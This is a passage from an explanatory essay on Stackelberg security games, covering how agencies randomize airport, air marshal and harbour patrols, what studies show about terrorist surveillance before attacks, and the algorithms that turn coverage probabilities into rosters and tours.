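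Korzhyk and colleagues also point out that the alternative model relies on a strong assumption of its own, that the attacker knows the defender's payoffs. He needs them because, if he cannot observe the odds, he has to work them out by reasoning about what the defender wants, whereas an attacker who observes the odds can ignore her payoffs. The researchers suggest that this may be why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model.

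The last reply is that an agency should assume the worst, which is that the attacker knows the odds. This is sound in a zero-sum game, because von Neumann's theorem guarantees that the defender loses nothing by it. In other games, the assumption is less cautious than it sounds.

In the two-target game, the best commitment gives the defender 2.27 only because the attacker knows the odds and goes to target 2. If he knows nothing and happens to attack target 1, she expects 0.64. She could instead cover target 1 on 52 percent of days, which gives her 1.16 wherever he attacks. This is her maximin strategy, the choice of a player who, in Conitzer's description, expects her opponent to do whatever is worst for her. The usual policy is cautious about what the attacker knows, but it still relies on him to pursue his own interests. (For many security games, the best commitment is also a best reply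 to an attacker who has not watched, as the next section explains.)

### What plotters did before their attacks

Much of the American evidence comes from the criminologist Brent Smith and his colleagues. A 2008 article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes how they examined 60 case studies of terrorist incidents in the United States over 25 years. Surveillance and intelligence gathering were among the most common preparations, along with thefts, weapons offences and bomb-making. About 44 percent of the terrorists lived within 30 miles of their targets, so many could have visited repeatedly.

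Planning lasted 92 days on average for ten international incidents and 14 days for environmental ones. The researchers also found that in 21 incidents attributed to "The Family", an environmental group that burned a Colorado ski resort in 1998, 85 percent of the known preparation took place within six days of the planned attack. Members typically inspected the target, bought bomb parts from local shops and chose a staging area nearby. An inspection can reveal a locked gate or a night watchman, but six days are too few to estimate how often a patrol comes by.

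The main report on the early research was *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, by Smith, Damphousse and Roberts (2006). A government summary of that project, *Terrorism Databases for Analysis*, says that preparation usually began three to four months before the planned incident. It lists meetings, phone calls, purchases and banking as the most common activities and does not mention surveillance. The contrast with the 2008 article may only reflect how the researchers grouped the activities, but it is a reason not to assume that attackers who prepared for months also watched their target for months.

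A larger study, *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), covers incidents planned or carried out in the United States from 1980 to 2016. Its data include the number of preparatory acts for 339 incidents and the length of planning for 273.

| Group | Two or fewer known preparatory acts | Planned in 20 days or less | Planned for 96 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
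| Environmental | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| Far right | 49% | 22% | 47% |
| Al-Qaeda and affiliates | 28% | 7% | 76% |
| Islamic State | 17% | 29% | 19% |
| Far left | 7% | 7% | 78% |
| All incidents | 43% | 26% | 48% |

About a quarter of the attackers, then, had at most 20 days to watch. The far-left and al-Qaeda plots, most of which took more than three months to plan, fit the model best. Of the two, the al-Qaeda plots are closer to what airport police and air marshals have in mind. The Islamic State plots involved many preparatory acts but usually took less than 96 days.

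These figures come mainly from federal court records, and a plotter who quietly walks through a terminal may leave no trace in them, so a small number of known acts doesn't prove that he did no reconnaissance. A high count of preparatory acts also doesn't show that anyone recorded how often the guards appeared. Someone may inspect a building several times to find the entrances and cameras without trying to estimate the odds of meeting a guard.

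Plots that involve surveillance are also more likely to fail. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* analyses American incidents from 1972 to 2013 and finds that surveillance was one of the activities that predicted police intervention. Police may have caught some plotters because someone saw them watching. Investigators may also learn more about the preparations when they stop a plot and can question the plotters. In either case, an attacker has a reason to watch less than the model assumes.

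### Can a slightly blurred view destroy the advantage?

Poor observation can cause a more basic problem than the attacker misjudging the odds. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader may lose the whole benefit of moving first if the follower's view of the leader's choice is even slightly unreliable.

In the small game from the previous section, the leader gives up one unit by playing Down, but if she openly commits to it, the follower plays Right and she earns 2. Now suppose the follower misreads her choice one time in a hundred.

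If he is sure that she will play Down, he will treat any sign of Up as a misreading and play Right anyway. But then she can switch to Up and get 3. He can foresee this, so he can't be sure of Down. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is Up and Left, where she gets 1, the same as if he had seen nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. The same game has another equilibrium in which the leader plays Down 99 percent of the time and Up 1 percent. When the follower sees Up, the leader is equally likely to have played Up or to have played Down and been misread. He is therefore willing to randomize when he sees Up, and plays Right about 49 percent of the time. The leader is then indifferent between Up and Down and expects a payoff of 1.99, almost as much as with perfect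 observation.

Van Damme and Hurkens proved that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium like this when the noise is small, and they gave a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, points out that Bagwell had noticed the mixed equilibrium himself, so the dispute was over which equilibrium to expect. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to more players and found that, for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives approximately when there is a little noise. Their result may not hold if the payoffs contain special coincidences such as ties, and an agency that scores its targets on a short scale may well create some.

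Huck and Müller examined the dispute in an experiment with 120 economics students in Berlin, who played a game with the same structure. A third of them played with perfect signals, a third with signals that were wrong 1 percent of the time, and a third with signals that were wrong 10 percent. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose the action that pays only if the follower responds to it.

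| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With 10 percent noise, most leaders began as Bagwell's argument predicts, but with experience they moved towards the commitment. By the fifth round, followers who received the signal for the commitment gave the reply the leader wanted in 18 of 19 cases with 1 percent noise and in 12 of 13 with 10 percent. Huck and Müller concluded that Bagwell's result did not describe experienced players. However, after every round their followers learned what the leader had really done, and a terrorist has no such chance to practise.

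A small cost of observing causes the same difficulty as noise. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice will not incur that cost to check it, so the leader has no reason to keep her commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a cost reduces the equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the follower saw nothing. Commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational, for example if they choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

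Applying these results to patrols takes some care. Korzhyk and colleagues summarize the debate by saying the leader keeps her advantage if she commits to a mixed strategy. But in van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, the leader chooses Up or Down at random without committing to a mixed strategy, and the follower gets an unreliable report of her choice. A security agency commits to the mixed strategy itself, and the attacker's view of it is unreliable because he sees a limited number of draws.

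Bagwell's reasoning can still apply in principle. An attacker who was certain of the odds could dismiss any run of observations as chance, so the agency could depart from those odds without affecting his choice. But he would have to trust his theory of the agency over months of evidence. A real attacker starts out unsure, so what he sees will influence him.

The reasoning also holds only if the agency would gain by secretly changing its odds. In the small game, the leader always gains by switching from Down to Up. But in the two-target game, the odds of 5/11 and 6/11 are also the defender's equilibrium odds when both sides choose at the same time. She may lose the favourable tie if the attacker observes poorly, but that gives her no reason to change the schedule.

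### When the attacker can see the patrol

The fourth premise is that the attacker does not know today's draw. This fits undercover marshals well but is doubtful for the other patrols, because drivers can see a checkpoint, passengers can see a dog, and anyone on the quay can see a patrol boat. An attacker who can watch these patrols to learn the odds can also see where they are now.

The damage depends on whether the attacker can still change his plan. If he can turn back at the sight of a checkpoint and try again tomorrow, his risk of capture may be almost zero even when the coverage probability is one half. If he has to choose a place and time before he can look, the standard model still works.

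Adversarial patrolling games drop the fourth premise. The defender moves between places on a map, and the attacker knows both her current position and the probability of each possible next move. He can wait until her position suits him and then attack somewhere else. An attack takes time, and it fails if she reaches the target before he finishes. Jain and colleagues mention two early studies of randomized patrols, both from 2008, one by Gatti on police and robbers and one by Agmon and colleagues on guarding a perimeter.

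In a simple example, a square fence has four posts, at the north, east, south and west. The patrol moves to a neighbouring post every ten minutes, and an intruder needs just over twenty minutes to break in. If the patrol always walks clockwise, the intruder waits until it has just left the north post and then breaks in there. The patrol visits only the east and south posts while he works, so he always succeeds.

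If the patrol tosses a coin at every post to choose its direction, it has a 50 percent chance of reaching any given post in its next two moves, wherever it is when the attacker starts. No other rule gives the least protected post a better chance, because the patrol visits only two of the four posts in two moves.

Both patrols spend a quarter of their time at each post in the long run, so their coverage probabilities are identical. Yet one patrol never catches the intruder, and the other catches him half the time. When the attacker can see the patrol, coverage probabilities alone don't describe the agency's strategy. The agency has to choose the odds of each move from each position.

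Randomizing does not help if the intruder needs less than twenty minutes, because the patrol can make only one move in that time. He can attack the post opposite the patrol, and the patrol cannot reach him whichever way the coin lands. The agency would then need a second patrol or a stronger fence.

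## Does the schedule still work if the attacker has not watched?

The airport police can use the same schedule whether or not the attacker has watched. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, including the one the airport police face, the odds an agency should commit to are also its equilibrium odds when the attacker has seen nothing. The proof does not cover air marshals, because their flights are grouped into tours, or agencies that face several attacks at once.

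### The same odds, a lower payoff

In the two-target game, the defender's odds are still 5/11 and 6/11 when the attacker cannot observe them and both sides in effect choose at the same time. The attacker's odds in that equilibrium have to balance what the patrol is worth to her at each target. If he attacks target 1, having the patrol there improves her payoff by 8, from −3 to 5. At target 2 it improves her payoff by 17, from −7 to 10. If he attacks target 1 with probability *a*, she is indifferent when 8*a* = 17(1 − *a*), so *a* = 17/25. He attacks target 2 with probability 8/25, and she expects

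17/25 × 7/11 + 8/25 × 25/11 = 1.16.

The defender's expected payoff is 2.27 if the attacker has watched, which is 1.11 more than if he hasn't. The attacker's surveillance doesn't change where she should send the patrol.

This is weaker support for the schedule than it may seem. Against an attacker who chooses between the targets with probabilities 17/25 and 8/25, every schedule earns the defender 1.16, even one that never changes. The defender's probability of 5/11 matters only because an attacker who worked out that the defender was using any other probability would want to change his own. Korzhyk and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium to test whether the committed schedule would still be reasonable against an attacker who has seen nothing. They do not argue that an agency should play a Nash equilibrium against such an attacker.

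The maximin schedule from the previous section earns 1.16 whether or not the attacker has watched, so the committed schedule is better for an agency that expects at least some attackers to watch and pursue their own interests.

### Why the two schedules coincide

The proof starts by constructing a zero-sum version of each security game, in which the attacker keeps his payoffs and the defender's are the negatives of his. In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, an attack on target 1 gives the defender 4 if the patrol is there and −4 if it isn't, and an attack on target 2 gives her 1 if the patrol is there and −2 if it isn't.

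Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender's equilibrium probabilities are the same in both games and only the attacker's differ. To convert the attacker's probabilities, we multiply the probability of attack at each target by the defender's gain from protection there, divide by the attacker's loss from it, and rescale the results to add up to 1. In the example, 17/25 × 8/8 and 8/25 × 17/3 are in the ratio 3 to 8, so in the twin the attacker chooses target 1 with probability 3/11 and target 2 with probability 8/11.

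The conversion works because it preserves both players' best responses. To compare two schedules, the defender multiplies the change in coverage at each target by the probability of an attack and the value of protection there, then adds up the results. The values of protection are different in the twin, but the new attack probabilities exactly offset the difference, so she ranks all schedules in the same order. The attacker's best responses stay the same because his payoffs have not changed.

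In a zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies are the same as her minimax strategies, which make the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible. Finding a minimax strategy requires only the attacker's payoffs, which are the same in the zero-sum game and the original. So the defender's Nash and minimax strategies also coincide in the original game. Probabilities of 5/11 and 6/11 limit the attacker's expected payoff to 4/11, and any other probabilities would let him expect more at one of the targets.

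Zero-sum games also have interchangeable equilibria, and security games inherit this property through the twin. The defender can take her strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker can take his from another, and the result is still an equilibrium, so a security agency doesn't have to guess which one the attacker has in mind. Many other games lack this property. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right, but they will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In a security game, the attacker also gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, although the defender may not.

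It remains to show that the best commitment is a minimax strategy. One might expect the defender sometimes to let the attacker have a higher payoff to draw him to a target she prefers. Under the subset property, where a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, she never needs to. Suppose her best commitment did give him more than the minimax payoff:

1. List the targets that he likes best under this commitment.
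2. Take a minimax schedule. It must give every listed target more coverage than the commitment does, because he expects less there.
3. Lower the coverage of the listed targets until each gives him very slightly more than the minimax payoff. The subset property makes this possible without changing the coverage of any other target.
4. He still prefers the listed targets, but each now has more coverage than under the original commitment, so the defender is better off. The original commitment was therefore not her best.

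For example, if the defender covers target 1 on only 30 percent of days, the attacker attacks it and her expected payoff is −0.6. If she covers target 1 on 45 percent of days and target 2 on 6/11 of days, he still attacks target 1, but her expected payoff rises to 0.6.

When interchangeable resources each cover one target, as at the airport, there is almost always only one such schedule. If *E* is the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker, a target that would give him more than *E* when unprotected needs the coverage

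**(uncovered payoff − *E*) ÷ (uncovered payoff − covered payoff),**

using his payoffs. The other targets need none. The exception is when his payoff from attacking some covered target is exactly *E*.

None of this holds for games in general. In the small game with rows Up and Down, the row player's best commitment is to play Down half the time, but in the only Nash equilibrium the row player never plays Down. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) studies another contest over limited forces, in which two commanders divide their budgets among battlefields, and shows that the two solutions coincide only under certain conditions.

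### Why tours change the answer

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets, which we can think of as flights. A single marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4.

| Flight | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

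No agency gains from an unopposed attack, but the analysis depends only on the differences between the defender's payoffs, so subtracting 10 from all of them would not change it.

The attacker never chooses flight 3 or 4, because he gets at least 3 from flight 2. If the marshal flies the first tour with probability *c*, the attacker expects 5 − 3*c* from flight 1 and 4 − *c* from flight 2. He prefers flight 1 as long as *c* is below one half. The defender also much prefers that he attack flight 1, so she does best by committing to split the marshal's time evenly between the tours. She expects 9.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in her favour. The marshal spends half the time on flights that nobody would attack, because more coverage of the first tour would make the attacker switch from flight 1 to flight 2.

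If the attacker has not watched, the marshal's absence cannot influence him. The defender then has no reason to protect flights 3 and 4, and in the only Nash equilibrium the marshal always flies the first tour. The attacker chooses flight 2, and the defender gets −2.

The problem arises because the marshal has to cover flights 1 and 2 equally. Suppose the marshal could always take the first tour but skip flight 1 a third of the time. Flight 2 would have full coverage and flight 1 would have two thirds, so the attacker would expect 3 from attacking either. If the attacker broke the tie in the defender's favour, she would expect 9.67. This schedule would also be a Nash strategy, though she would still get only −2 in the equilibrium without surveillance.

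A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger. But that leg would be unprotected only if the marshal did nothing when someone tried to hijack the aircraft, and the attacker would have to believe this. Korzhyk and colleagues think that would be hard to achieve.

For boats, the answer depends on the harbour. Korzhyk and colleagues count port patrols among the cases with the subset property, since a crew can often skip a site. But Guo and colleagues list patrol routes in ports among the constraints that can cause problems. They also point out that some resources protect everything within a certain radius, so the agency cannot choose which targets inside it to protect.

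Tours don't cause this problem if the game is zero-sum, because the best commitment is then always a minimax strategy. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that many security games, including some deployed systems, have used zero-sum payoffs. An air marshal service could therefore ignore the problem if it believed that its payoff for every outcome was exactly the opposite of the attacker's.

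### How often do the schedules differ?

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how common such examples are. For each setting, they generated 1,000 games with ten targets and random whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. The settings differed in the number of defender resources, the number of attacks, how many targets a resource had to cover together, and how many such groups of targets were available. For each game, they computed a best commitment and then searched for an attacker strategy that would form a Nash equilibrium with it.

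When there was a single attack and each resource covered a single target, the researchers always found one, as the theorem requires. When a resource had to cover two or three targets, the search failed in fewer than 6 percent of games. The failures disappeared as more groups of targets became available, probably because a planner with many overlapping groups can lower the coverage of one target by switching among them.

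The low failure rate in random games is encouraging for air marshals, since most of their tours have two flights and there are many tours to choose from. But real tours follow an airline's timetable, and the values of an outbound and a return flight are probably related, so the air marshal service's own game could still be one of the failures. The service could check by running the same search on its own payoffs, at least for a small part of its network.

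### Ties that cannot be broken

Tours can cause a second problem, which matters only if the attacker has watched. When one resource has to cover several targets together, the defender may be unable to break a tie in her favour, as in an earlier example.

The standard schedule can be arbitrarily worse than an alternative. Guo and colleagues constructed a family of games in which the standard schedule guarantees only 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* grows with the size of the game, while another schedule guarantees 1/2.

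A target is inducible if some schedule makes it the attacker's single best choice. In randomly generated games with 100 targets and one resource, only 15 to 30 percent of targets were inducible. Most of the others are probably targets that no sensible attacker would choose, so the figure doesn't mean that the standard solution usually fails. However, an agency that uses the payoffs this solution predicts to decide how many marshals to hire may hire too few.

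A simple precaution is to calculate the defender's payoff under both kinds of tie. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) does this for a defender who randomly chooses which network connections to monitor. It keeps the usual assumption that the attacker knows the odds but not which connections are currently monitored.

### Several attacks at once

The equivalence also assumes that the attacker strikes only one target. This matters for air marshals because the hijackers of 11 September 2001 seized four aircraft. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the equivalence can fail with two attacks, even when each resource covers a single target.

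In one of their examples, the defender has one patrol and three targets.

| Target | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

An attack on target 1 is a disaster even if the patrol is there. Against a single attack, the best commitment covers target 1 two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. This is also the defender's strategy in a Nash equilibrium where the attacker strikes target 1 with probability 3/5, just often enough to make guarding it worthwhile.

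Now suppose the attacker can strike two different targets. If he has watched, the defender should keep the same schedule. It leaves him indifferent among the targets, and the defender expects to lose 5 if he chooses 2 and 3. If he hasn't watched, that schedule is no longer an equilibrium strategy. For guarding target 1 to be worthwhile, he would have to strike it with probability 6/5, twice the earlier figure, which is impossible. In the only Nash equilibrium, the patrol never visits target 1, the attacker always strikes it, and the defender expects to lose 12.5.

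The patrol at target 1 is useful almost entirely as a deterrent, and it can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. In the random games with two or three attacks, and in most of the other settings, the best commitment was often not a Nash strategy.

### When the agency does not know whether he watches

For these harder cases, Korzhyk and colleagues proposed a larger game in which the attacker observes the defender's odds with probability *p*obs and otherwise sees nothing. The defender has to choose her odds without knowing whether the attacker observes them. If *p*obs is 1, this is the Stackelberg game, and if it is 0, it is the simultaneous one. Any schedule that is right in both is also an equilibrium schedule for every value in between, so an airport police force with such a schedule does not need to estimate *p*obs.

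In the four-flight example, the defender needs only a rough estimate of how likely the attacker is to have watched. If an attacker who has not watched goes for flight 2, the even split earns −2.5, slightly less than the −2 from always flying the first tour. Against an attacker who has watched, the even split earns 9.5, while the fixed tour still earns −2. The even split, which is the committed schedule, is therefore better whenever the chance that he has watched is above 1 in 24.

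In some games, the leader has to choose at random between commitments. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) describes a game with two actions for the leader in which she has two equally good commitments. She can play the first action either 8/9 or 1/9 of the time. Even if the follower observes her odds 99 percent of the time, she can't always choose the same commitment, because a follower who saw nothing would expect it and she would gain by secretly using the other. In the only equilibrium, she tosses a coin to decide between them. An agency in this position would draw one of two sets of odds at random and then keep to it.

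Their example isn't a security game. Their method for solving such games starts with a short list of possible lotteries and finds an equilibrium among them. It then adds the leader's best lottery against the follower's strategy and repeats until no new lottery helps the leader. They proved that the method ends after a finite number of steps.

The attacker may instead know more than the odds that each target is protected. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) considers an attacker who learns whether a few targets are protected that day. The best schedule then becomes hard to compute, even in a simple case where it is normally easy.

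### Attackers who watch for a few weeks

A real attacker probably knows something about the schedule, but not everything. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models an attacker who starts with a belief about the odds of each roster, sees a fixed number of daily rosters, updates his belief after each, and then attacks the target that looks best. In the simplest version, he begins as if he had already seen every possible roster once.

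The defender can do better when the attacker watches for longer, even in a zero-sum game. In one example, a single patrol guards one of two targets each day. An unguarded target 1 is worth 1 to the attacker, an unguarded target 2 is worth 0.99, and a guarded target is worth nothing. If he watches for one day, he attacks whichever target he did not see guarded, and the defender's best schedule loses 0.497 on average. If he watches for two days, he may see each target guarded once. He then thinks they are equally guarded and attacks target 1, because it is worth more. The defender can exploit this by guarding target 1 on about 61 percent of days, which cuts her average loss to 0.469.

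That schedule helps her only if she has guessed his habits correctly. An attacker who had watched for months would notice the gap at target 2 and attack there, and she would lose about 0.60. With the standard schedule she loses 0.497 whatever he knows, so switching would risk an extra loss of 0.11 for a gain of 0.03.

An, Kempe and colleagues found much larger gains from planning for the attacker's true number of observations in random games that were not zero-sum. These games had five targets, one patrol and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table shows how many points the defender lost by not planning this way.

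| Attacker's observations | Defender assumes 1 | Defender assumes 10 | Standard schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 0 | 26.2 |

Overestimating the number of observations the attacker would make hurt the defender less than underestimating it. A defender who assumed one observation when the attacker made ten did worse than with the standard schedule. The advantage over the standard schedule was similar with payoff data from the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport.

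These gains depend heavily on what the defender knows about the attacker's initial belief. In the experiments' usual setting, the attacker starts by thinking that every roster is equally likely, and this belief counts as much as 55 observations, so after ten real ones it still has about 85 percent of the weight. The defender knows this and can exploit how slowly the attacker's belief changes. The advantage was smaller when the attacker began with a better guess, based on the standard solution to a zero-sum version of the game.

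The model also requires the agency to know how long the attacker will watch. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) lets the attacker decide. After each observation, he either attacks or keeps watching. Each observation lowers his payoff by the same amount, for example because someone might notice him, but changes his belief less than the one before, so at some point he must stop watching and attack.

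The attacker will make only a limited number of observations, and the limit can be calculated. In the two-target game, if he starts as though he had seen the patrol once at each target and each day of watching lowers his utility by 0.1, he will watch for at most 78 days and may stop far sooner.

On average over 20 random games for each setting, a schedule based on this model did better than one based on a fixed number of observations, which did better than the standard schedule. It stayed ahead when the defender moderately overestimated the cost of watching. As that cost fell, it approached the standard schedule. But in all these tests the simulated attacker followed the new model exactly, so the results show what the agency could gain if real attackers behaved as the model assumes.

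*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* presents RECON, an algorithm that looks for a schedule that still works when the attacker's observations are noisy and when patrols do not go exactly as planned. The paper avoids describing how the attacker learns.

### Is it worth planning for a short watch?

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, argue that agencies with zero-sum payoffs can often keep the standard schedule. It guarantees the defender a minimum payoff wherever the attack comes, so an attacker's mistakes can only help her. A schedule tailored to those mistakes might help her more, but the gain is limited by how far the attacker misjudges the coverage, and he misjudges it less the longer he watches.

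They proved that with payoffs between −1 and 1, the most she can gain by tailoring is roughly proportional to √(ln(*mdk*)/*k*), where *m* is the number of resources, *d* is the largest number of targets that one resource can cover, and *k* is the number of observations. This limit does not depend on the total number of targets.

The guarantee is loose for realistic periods of watching. With three dog teams and 92 days of watching, the bound in the proof is about 0.50, a quarter of the payoff scale. After 1,000 days it is about 0.18. The true gain may be much smaller, as it was in the game with target values 1 and 0.99.

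They also found a case in which tailoring helps a great deal. Suppose the attacker makes only five observations and the defender can cover any 126 targets at once. She can use ten rosters equally often, with each of 252 targets on a different set of five. Whichever rosters he sees, at least one target is missing from all of them. He attacks a target he has never seen protected, although it is protected half the time. To do the same against ten observations, she would need to cover more than 92,000 targets at once.

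When payoffs are not zero-sum, the standard schedule can do badly even if the attacker watches for a long time. In an example from Blum and colleagues, the defender loses almost half a point on their scale by using it. This happens because the best commitment leaves the attacker indifferent between targets. The standard analysis assumes he then chooses the target that is better for the defender, but his estimate of the schedule is as likely to tip him towards the other one.

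The two-target game has the same weakness. If the patrol is at target 1 exactly 5/11 of the time, the attacker's expected payoff is the same at either target. If he relies on his own count of patrols, he will choose each target about half the time, however long he watches. The defender's expected payoff is then about 1.45 instead of 2.27. Patrolling target 1 more often makes him more likely to choose target 2, but it also lowers her payoff when he does.

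| Days of watching | Defender expects with 5/11 at target 1 | Best share at target 1 | Defender expects with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.40 | about 46% | 1.41 |
| 92 | 1.50 | about 47% | 1.56 |

Over these periods, planning for the attacker's limited view would barely change the schedule or improve the result. Such an agency loses little by using the standard odds with a small margin, but it shouldn't expect the 2.27 calculated in the standard solution.

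## How does a probability become a flight roster or a boat patrol?

An agency that uses the standard odds has to calculate them and then draw up rosters that marshals or boat crews can follow. Both steps are easy when each guard protects a single place, but when a marshal has to cover several flights together, the calculation can produce odds that no set of rosters will match.

### One calculation for each target

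Conitzer and Sandholm's method, described earlier, does a separate calculation for each target that the attacker might choose and keeps the best result. Each calculation is a linear program, which means that the goal and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software solves it quickly. If each guard can protect any one target, the program for target *t* maximizes the defender's expected payoff from an attack on *t* under three conditions:

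- every coverage probability is between 0 and 1,
- the coverage probabilities add up to no more than the number of guards, and
- no other target offers the attacker a higher expected payoff than *t*.

In the earlier example with four targets and two guards, all four programs give the same coverage probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The defender expects −0.5 if the attack is on target 1, −1.7 on target 2, −1.5 on target 3 and −4.7 on target 4, so she keeps the result for target 1.

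Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) combined these calculations into a single program, ERASER, in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. It has a yes-or-no variable for each target to mark which one is attacked.

They also found a faster algorithm, ORIGAMI, for games with interchangeable guards who each protect one target. It starts with the target that is worth most to the attacker when unprotected and adds coverage until that target is worth no more to him than the next one. It then adds coverage to both until their value to him matches the third's, and continues until the guards run out or some target has full coverage. The table shows ORIGAMI applied to the four-target example.

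| Attacker's best payoff | Target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Guards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The shortcut doesn't use the defender's payoffs. It works because the best commitment in these games is also a minimax strategy, as the previous section explained.

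### Coverage instead of rosters

Conitzer and Sandholm's original version has one unknown per roster. That was manageable at the Los Angeles airport, which had roughly 800 ways to assign the dogs to terminals. But the number of rosters grows quickly. In random games with 20 targets and five guards, which have 15,504 possible assignments, the solver behind ARMOR took nearly five minutes on average. ERASER took two thousandths of a second, because it has one coverage probability per target instead of one unknown per roster.

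The list is even longer when each marshal flies a tour of several flights. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues consider 100 flights and ten marshals who each fly a tour of three. There can be up to 100,000 tours, and therefore more than 10⁴³ rosters.

ERASER produces only coverage probabilities, so the agency still needs a lottery over rosters that matches them. If the guards are interchangeable and each protects one target, such a lottery always exists. One way to build it is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line. In the four-target example, target 1 covers the stretch from 0 to 1/2, target 2 runs from there to 5/6, target 3 to 4/3 and target 4 to 2. We pick a random point between 0 and 1, send one guard to the target at that point, and send the other to the target at the point 1 further along. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two guards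 never go to the same target, and each target gets a guard with the right probability.

| Guards at | Probability |
|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| Targets 1 and 4 | 1/6 |
| Targets 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 1/6 |

Other lotteries give the same coverage, and the choice among them matters if the attacker can see part of the day's roster. Under this lottery, anyone who sees a guard at target 2 knows that the other guard is at target 4 and that targets 1 and 3 are unguarded. A lottery that sometimes used the other two pairs would reveal less.

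Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, solved the same problem for guards who differ, for example when some dog teams can work only in certain terminals. Their linear program finds the probability that each guard is at each target. They then use a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann to turn this table of probabilities into a mixture of definite rosters, which is always possible if no row or column adds up to more than 1. A computer can find the mixture quickly, and the mixture contains a modest number of rosters.

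### Tours that do not fit together

For air marshals, Kiekintveld and his co-authors extended ERASER into ERASER-C, which assigns each tour a probability. It calculates a flight's coverage by adding the probabilities of the tours that include it. This can go wrong when tours overlap.

Suppose two marshals can choose from four tours: flights 1 and 2, flights 2 and 3, flights 1 and 3, or flights 4 and 5. If each tour has a probability of one half, the probabilities add up to 2, which matches the number of marshals. Flights 1, 2 and 3 each appear in two tours, so they seem to have a marshal every day. Flights 4 and 5 seem to have a marshal on half the days.

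No lottery over rosters can achieve this. Covering flights 1 to 3 takes both marshals, so if those flights always have a marshal, flights 4 and 5 never do. The sums are misleading because they count a flight twice when it has two marshals. If one marshal takes flights 1 and 2 and the other takes flights 2 and 3, the second marshal on flight 2 adds nothing in the model. If flights 4 and 5 have a marshal half the time, flights 1 to 3 can have one at most five sixths of the time on average.

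Jain, Kardeş and colleagues give an example in which ERASER-C makes this kind of mistake. There are five flights in a ring, each tour joins two neighbouring flights, and no two marshals may share a flight. With three marshals available, ERASER-C reports that every flight has full coverage. In fact, only two tours fit into the ring without sharing a flight, so one marshal stays at home and one flight goes without. The best schedule rotates evenly among five rosters and covers each flight 80 percent of the time. With the payoffs in the example, the defender expects −0.2 instead of the 1 that full coverage would bring. (The rule against sharing matters here, since three marshals could otherwise cover all five flights.)

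Both examples contain a ring with an odd number of flights. Trips of one outbound and one return flight can't form such a ring, because the flights along any chain of tours alternate between outbound and return. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best commitment for such trips is easy to compute if the marshals are interchangeable. Their result covers the simple international trips that IRIS was built for, but not domestic tours through several cities.

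Even with out-and-back trips, differences in which trips marshals can fly can make the calculated coverage impossible to schedule. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, C and D. One marshal can fly either A and C or B and D, and another can fly either A and D or B and C. If each marshal divides the time equally between the two trips, the coverage probabilities for each flight add up to 100%. But the two marshals always share exactly one flight, so they cover only three of the four. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games of this kind, even when the payoffs are zero-sum. Marshals from different home cities may not have this problem, because an out-and-back trip from Los Angeles shares no flights with one from New York.

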